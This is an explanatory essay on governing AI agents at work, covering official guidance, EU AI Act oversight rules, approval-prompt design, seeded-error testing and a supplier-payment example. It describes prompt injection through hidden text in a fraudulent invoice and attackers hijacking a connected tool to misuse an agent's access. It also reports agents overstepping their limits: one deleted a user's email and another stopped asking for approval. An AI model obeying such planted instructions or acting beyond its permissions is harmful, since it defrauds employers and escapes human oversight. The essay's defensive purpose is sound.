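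Some designs seem more likely than others to lose their effect over time. Once employees expect a 30-second wait for an answer, they can read email in the meantime, and if they have to enter their own answer first, they can type anything. A link to the relevant contract clause may stay effective longer because it leads to new evidence each time, though employees still have to open it. Zhang and colleagues worry that users of their panel would start looking only at the score, and suggest occasionally making them check a claim by hand.

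A design might also teach people something they can use without it. Ghosh and colleagues cite research on partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user, and contrastive ones, which show why the AI chose one option over a plausible alternative. In some cases these supported longer-term learning without reducing accuracy on the immediate task. An employee who learned why one contract clause was riskier than another could then judge the next summary better, even in a tool that offered no explanation.

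## What organisations deploying AI agents can do

An employer can reduce the harm from misplaced trust without changing how much staff trust an agent. An agent that can't send email can't forward invoices to a stranger, even if a tired employee would have approved the message. The employer also decides which files the agent can open, which settings it starts with and what to tell staff about it. Governments and security bodies now publish advice on these choices, but little of it is binding.

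### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed advice is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also recommend human approval before high-impact actions and, when the stakes are high, agreement among several agents as well. Organisations that kept to low-risk tasks would rarely need these safeguards, so the agencies presumably expect many to use agents for riskier ones.

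Organisations deploying AI agents can consult two documents from NIST, the American standards institute. Its AI Risk Management Framework describes how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. Its Zero Trust Architecture describes networks that check every request for access, even one from inside the organisation.

Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised it on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The last part has limits, because an employee can take responsibility for reading a draft but not for a file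 permission she can't see. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, also lists ten risks for AI agents. The ninth is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes attackers who use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to get people to approve something unsafe or fraudulent. Attackers can therefore target the approval prompt itself. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* gives fraud through an invoice assistant as an example. Its recommended defences include explicit confirmation, logs that nobody can alter and visual cues that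 set high-impact actions apart. Palo Alto Networks and PointGuard AI both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the risk, but the mechanism is plausible.

| Document | Legal force for a private company |
|---|---|
| NIST's two documents | Voluntary |
| Joint guidance from the cyber agencies | Advisory |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary, though other laws still apply to what an agent does |
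| OWASP's list | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 4, on AI literacy | Binding now |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, on human oversight | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stop it safely through a "stop" button or something similar, a control Summer Yue did not have on her phone when her agent began deleting email.

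Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the students in the app-store experiment accepted permissions they knew were dangerous. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the law. One difficulty is that Article 14 of the Act governs how the supplier builds the system, while the employer controls the deadlines and workloads that lead people to click without reading.

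According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. High-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among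 the Annex III areas. Annex III would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that drafts payments to suppliers.

The duty on AI literacy is broader, because it covers any organisation that uses AI at work. The original law required employers to ensure that their staff were AI literate. According to the recitals of the July regulation, employers must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller companies.

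### Assessing an agent without the demonstration

The guidance and the earlier experiments suggest the following order of work. The evidence for some steps is much better than for others.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Assess the agent's access and the consequences of failure | Expert judgement |
| Review file permissions | Incidents and surveys |
| Grant only the access the task needs | Incidents and expert judgement |
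| Choose defaults and name who approved them | Experiments on defaults; expert judgement on naming someone |
| Keep human approval for a few consequential actions | Experiments and expert judgement |
| Tell staff what the company's approval covers | Judgement |
| Log actions and make them reversible | Incidents and expert judgement |
| Widen or narrow the agent's authority in stages | Expert judgement |

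Whoever assesses the agent should work from its technical documents and a test account, and preferably skip the supplier's demonstration, which shows only that the agent can do the job when all goes well. The assessor needs to know what the agent can read, what it can change or send, and who outside the company can write text that it will read. The assessor should also write down the worst irreversible action the agent could take and how long it would take anyone to notice. If an agent reads strangers' messages, opens confidential files and can send data out, one planted instruction could cause a leak. Removing any one of those three abilities prevents this kind of leak.

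The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests checking whether an agent is the right solution. Sometimes the organisation could simplify the task or stop doing it. Those options are easy to overlook once a supplier has offered to automate the work.

Organisations can test file permissions by signing in with an ordinary employee's access and asking the assistant for salaries, redundancy plans, passwords and customers' bank details. The assistant could show anything it finds to any employee with the same access. This test misses files that nobody thinks to ask about, so organisations should also list the files that are open to all staff and those without an owner. In Syskit's survey, which Poireault reports, 39% of organisations had confirmed a security incident in the past two years linked to wrong settings or excessive access in Microsoft 365. About another 51% suspected an incident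 or had one they hadn't confirmed. These incidents did not necessarily involve AI, but an assistant searches the same badly protected files.

### Narrow access and deliberate defaults

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners includes an invented example of convenience leading to excessive access. To reduce friction, a company gives its procurement agent access to the finance system, email and contracts. Nobody reviews these permissions after the first day. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent is trusted and does similar things every day.

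The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, only the access its task requires, and credentials that expire when the job ends. They also recommend that the system check permission at every request. In another of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling add-on, a customer-support agent keeps using a permission granted at start-up, and the attacker gains access to billing and refunds. The recommendations and the scenario are expert judgement about how attacks work, but real cases are consistent with them, including the theft of long-lasting tokens from the AI chat tool Drift.

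Organisations should choose default settings deliberately, because many people keep them. For each setting that affects what the agent can do on its own, the organisation should record the choice, the reason, the date and the name of whoever approved it. Naming the approver keeps people from assuming that someone else made the decision. The record should also include a review date, since updates can change the settings.

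The agencies recommend defaults that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This helps only when the agent, or software monitoring it, detects the uncertainty. If neither does, an agent that misreads an invoice will carry on. The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and that the agent should never make that decision or change its own privileges.

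### Fewer approvals, with more to go on

An employer has to choose whether an agent asks for approval of every action or only of the few that matter. At the 39 seconds people typically took with the fullest prompts in Hossain's experiment, 100 approvals a day would take someone 65 minutes, while eight would take about five. Someone with eight prompts a day is far more likely to still be reading them at the end of the week, although no experiment has yet shown how low the number must be to keep people reading.

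The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a person needs to approve actions such as deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network. Some companies using Claude Code set similar limits, according to customer interviews published by Anthropic. An engineering manager at Garner Health had set automated review not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto switches to checking each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. At Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so the interviews show what is possible but not how well it works.

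If nobody should ever approve an action, blocking it is better than asking for approval. Where approval is necessary, the prompt should show the user's original request, exactly what the action will do and whether anyone can reverse it. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach. This would have helped the practitioner whose agent stopped asking for approval and carried on.

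The timing of a prompt matters too. Salerno and colleagues describe work by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming everything at the end. This preference doesn't show that people caught more errors, but an early check can stop a mistake before the agent builds more steps on it.

### Telling staff and keeping a way back

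Employees will draw conclusions from the company's approval of a tool whether or not the company explains what the approval covers. The company can use a short notice to state what the IT department checked, when, and what remains the employee's job. For example, the department may have approved how the supplier stores data but not tested the accuracy of the answers. The notice belongs inside the tool, near the button people use, because few will remember an email sent months earlier. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notices help employees match their trust to the tool's reliability, and employees could ignore a vague one as they do other disclaimers.

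A company can use an agent's logs to find out what happened, and can repair the damage if the agent's actions are reversible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise preventing agents from writing to their own logs and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. They acknowledge that agents' logs can be very long, repetitive and hard to interpret. A company therefore needs someone with time to read a sample, and alerts for a few clear signs of trouble, such as an agent opening a folder it has never used before.

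Organisations can make an agent's actions reversible with simple changes. The agent can save emails as drafts instead of sending them, and move files to a bin that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. Organisations can also hold outgoing payments for a few hours before they reach the bank. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails is a reason to add such delays before they seem necessary.

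### Measuring calibration at work

Most companies already track how many employees use an AI tool, how often they accept its suggestions and how satisfied they are. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. Fewer interruptions are convenient, but none of these figures measures whether people stop the actions they should stop.

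To find out, a company can seed harmless errors among an agent's ordinary requests. It changes the text of an occasional request so that the action looks wrong, and sets the software to block that action even if the employee approves it. The company can then calculate d′ and c from the shares of seeded errors and correct actions that employees approve. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag.

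Planted errors need to resemble real failures. A duplicate invoice with a slightly different number tests whether employees make the checks that matter, which an obvious error such as a draft addressed to "Mickey Mouse" would not. Planted errors should also be rare, because employees who expect them often will probably check more carefully than they normally would.

When seeded errors are rare, results take longer to collect and are less precise. If a team refuses 24 of 30 seeded errors, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. A company would have to wait months to learn how one employee is doing, and by then the tool might have changed. It makes more sense to measure teams, or to compare two designs of the approval screen.

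Seeded errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought of, so the company should also have someone check a random sample of the outputs that employees accepted fully against the original documents. If 100 accepted outputs contain no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate. Someone should also check a sample of the outputs that employees rejected, since rejecting good drafts wastes time.

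### Fair tests for staff

Employees should know that tests take place, but not when. Announcing the tests will make some people more careful, so the results may make the company look slightly better than it is. If the tests are permanent and everyone knows it, that extra care also helps protect the company. Secret tests would be more accurate but might damage employees' trust in their employer, and employees who suspect that every prompt is a trick may also refuse good actions.

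Individual consent is a weak safeguard at work, because an employee may worry about how a refusal will look to her manager. Consulting staff or their representatives on the rules beforehand and limiting what managers can see protects employees better. Team results are enough to show that a prompt isn't working. Managers shouldn't use individual scores for pay or discipline, and test messages shouldn't frighten people with false news of redundancies or a relative's illness. In the EU, using another AI system to score individual employees might bring that system under the high-risk rules for employment.

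The company should tell employees straight away that an error was a test, whether or not they caught it. In Jones's experiments, people learned from feedback how far to trust an adviser. The message has to explain that the company planted the error, and should give the agent's real error rate if it is known. Otherwise the tests would lead employees to think the agent is worse than it is.

Who takes the blame for a real mistake also matters. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair if he has the time, information and authority to check. If a manager expects 300 approvals in a morning, the manager is mostly responsible for a bad one.

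### An agent that drafts supplier payments

Suppose that a wholesaler receives 200 invoices a week, and wants an agent to read them and prepare the payments. The task is neither low-risk nor entirely non-sensitive, so a company following the cyber agencies strictly would begin by having the agent only sort the invoices. If that goes well, it could set up the drafting agent like this. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

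| Part of the design | Setting |
|---|---|
| Can read | The invoices mailbox, purchase orders, delivery records and approved supplier list |
| Can create | Draft payments |
| Can't do | Release payments, change bank details, send email, browse the web or open other mailboxes |
| Identity | Its own account, with credentials that expire each day |
| If documents don't match | Stops and passes the invoice to an employee |
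| New features from the supplier | Off until the head of finance approves them in writing |
| Way back | Approved payments wait until 4 p.m. before going to the bank |
| Logs | Kept for a year, where the agent can't edit them |

An attacker might email the mailbox in the name of a real supplier, give new bank details and claim in hidden text that the finance department has verified them. The agent may well be fooled. But the accounting software fills in the account number from the approved supplier list, so the draft payment still goes to the old account, even if nobody spots the fraud in an approval prompt. An employee who wants to change the details has to phone the supplier on the number already on file, and a second employee has to confirm the change.

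For the first 12 weeks, an employee reviews every draft, about 40 a day. The screen shows the draft beside the invoice, purchase order and delivery record. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, copies the amounts and marks any differences, because an explanation written by the agent could repeat an attacker's claims. The employee can approve the draft, send it back for correction or reject the invoice.

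The notice beside the approve button might read:

> The IT department has checked which systems this agent can open and how the supplier stores our data, but not this payment. Compare the amount and the goods with the purchase order before you approve. The agent can misread invoices, and a fraudulent email can mislead it. We sometimes add test errors, which never reach the bank, and we report results only for the whole team. If you are unsure, you can send the draft back without it counting against you.

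The company adds four seeded errors a week, such as a duplicate invoice or a quantity that doesn't match the delivery. After 24 weeks it might see the following results.

| Measure | Weeks 1–12 | Weeks 13–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff satisfied with the agent | 72% | 88% |
| Average time per approval | 40 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Seeded errors refused | 36 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Correct drafts refused | 48 of about 2,400 | 24 of about 2,400 |
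| d′ | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| c | −0.7 | −1.2 |

Employees now refuse fewer correct drafts, but they approve half of the seeded errors instead of a quarter. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). Someone who saw only the first two rows would miss it and call the result a success. Most of the change is in c, so employees have mainly become more willing to accept drafts, with a smaller loss in their ability to tell good drafts from bad.

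The company could decide in advance how to respond to such results and other risks. For instance, if employees reject fewer than 30 of 48 seeded errors, the agent would go back to drafting only payments under £2,000 until the approval screen works better. Any payment to an account outside the supplier list would stop the agent altogether. A new model from the AI supplier would have to pass a test on a set of invoices, some containing planted instructions, before it handles real ones.

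To decide whether to widen an agent's authority, an organisation needs to know how often the agent is wrong and how often people notice its errors.

wrong payments per year = payments × share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts approved

Suppose audits and suppliers' monthly statements put the agent's error rate at 0.2%. Of the 10,000 payments a year, 8,000 are for less than £500 and match their purchase orders exactly. If employees approve a quarter of the wrong drafts, four of these 8,000 payments go out wrong each year. If the company releases them without approval, 16 do. Dropping the approvals, which take 40 seconds each, saves about 89 hours a year, worth some £2,200 at £25 an hour. This saves money overall if the 12 extra wrong payments cost less than about £185 each on average. They probably do, because honest suppliers usually return duplicate payments.

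If employees approve half of the wrong drafts, dropping the approvals adds only eight wrong payments, and the break-even cost rises to about £280. The company loses less by removing a poor human check, but the agent is no safer, and the company might do better to replace the check with one that works. The calculation also leaves out deliberate attacks, which could affect a hundred invoices in one afternoon. A daily limit of, say, £5,000 on unapproved payments would contain that loss.

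### Workarounds and needless refusals

All of this takes time, and employees who find the approved tool too slow may use their own, as surveys suggest many already do. At Nuro, according to Anthropic, engineers hated "babysitting approval prompts", but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer built a system that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person. He dropped it when Anthropic released automated review, but his system shows that a company can respond to complaints about approval prompts without removing every check.

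Companies can also match the length of the assessment to the agent's access. A tool that rewrites text an employee pastes in, under a contract that protects the data, might need a week at most. An agent that can send money needs longer. If employees have to wait three months for either, they will probably start using the rewriting tool without permission. The company can check for this by tracking how long requests take and surveying staff anonymously about which tools they use.

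The harm from rejecting an agent is harder to see than the harm from a leak. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. This is reasonable advice for a power station, but a small company that followed it everywhere could reject an agent that is safer than its current methods. Employees who enter payments by hand also type wrong amounts and fall for false invoices. The wholesaler should therefore test its manual process with the same seeded errors before it introduces the agent. If its staff get 0.5% of payments wrong, an agent with a 0.2% error rate would be an improvement.

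Whoever rejects a tool should record what would change the decision, such as separate accounts for agents or a setting that blocks outgoing email. The company can then reconsider the tool when the supplier adds the missing feature. Otherwise, an assistant that was rightly refused in 2025 may stay banned long after the problem has been fixed, while employees use it at home.
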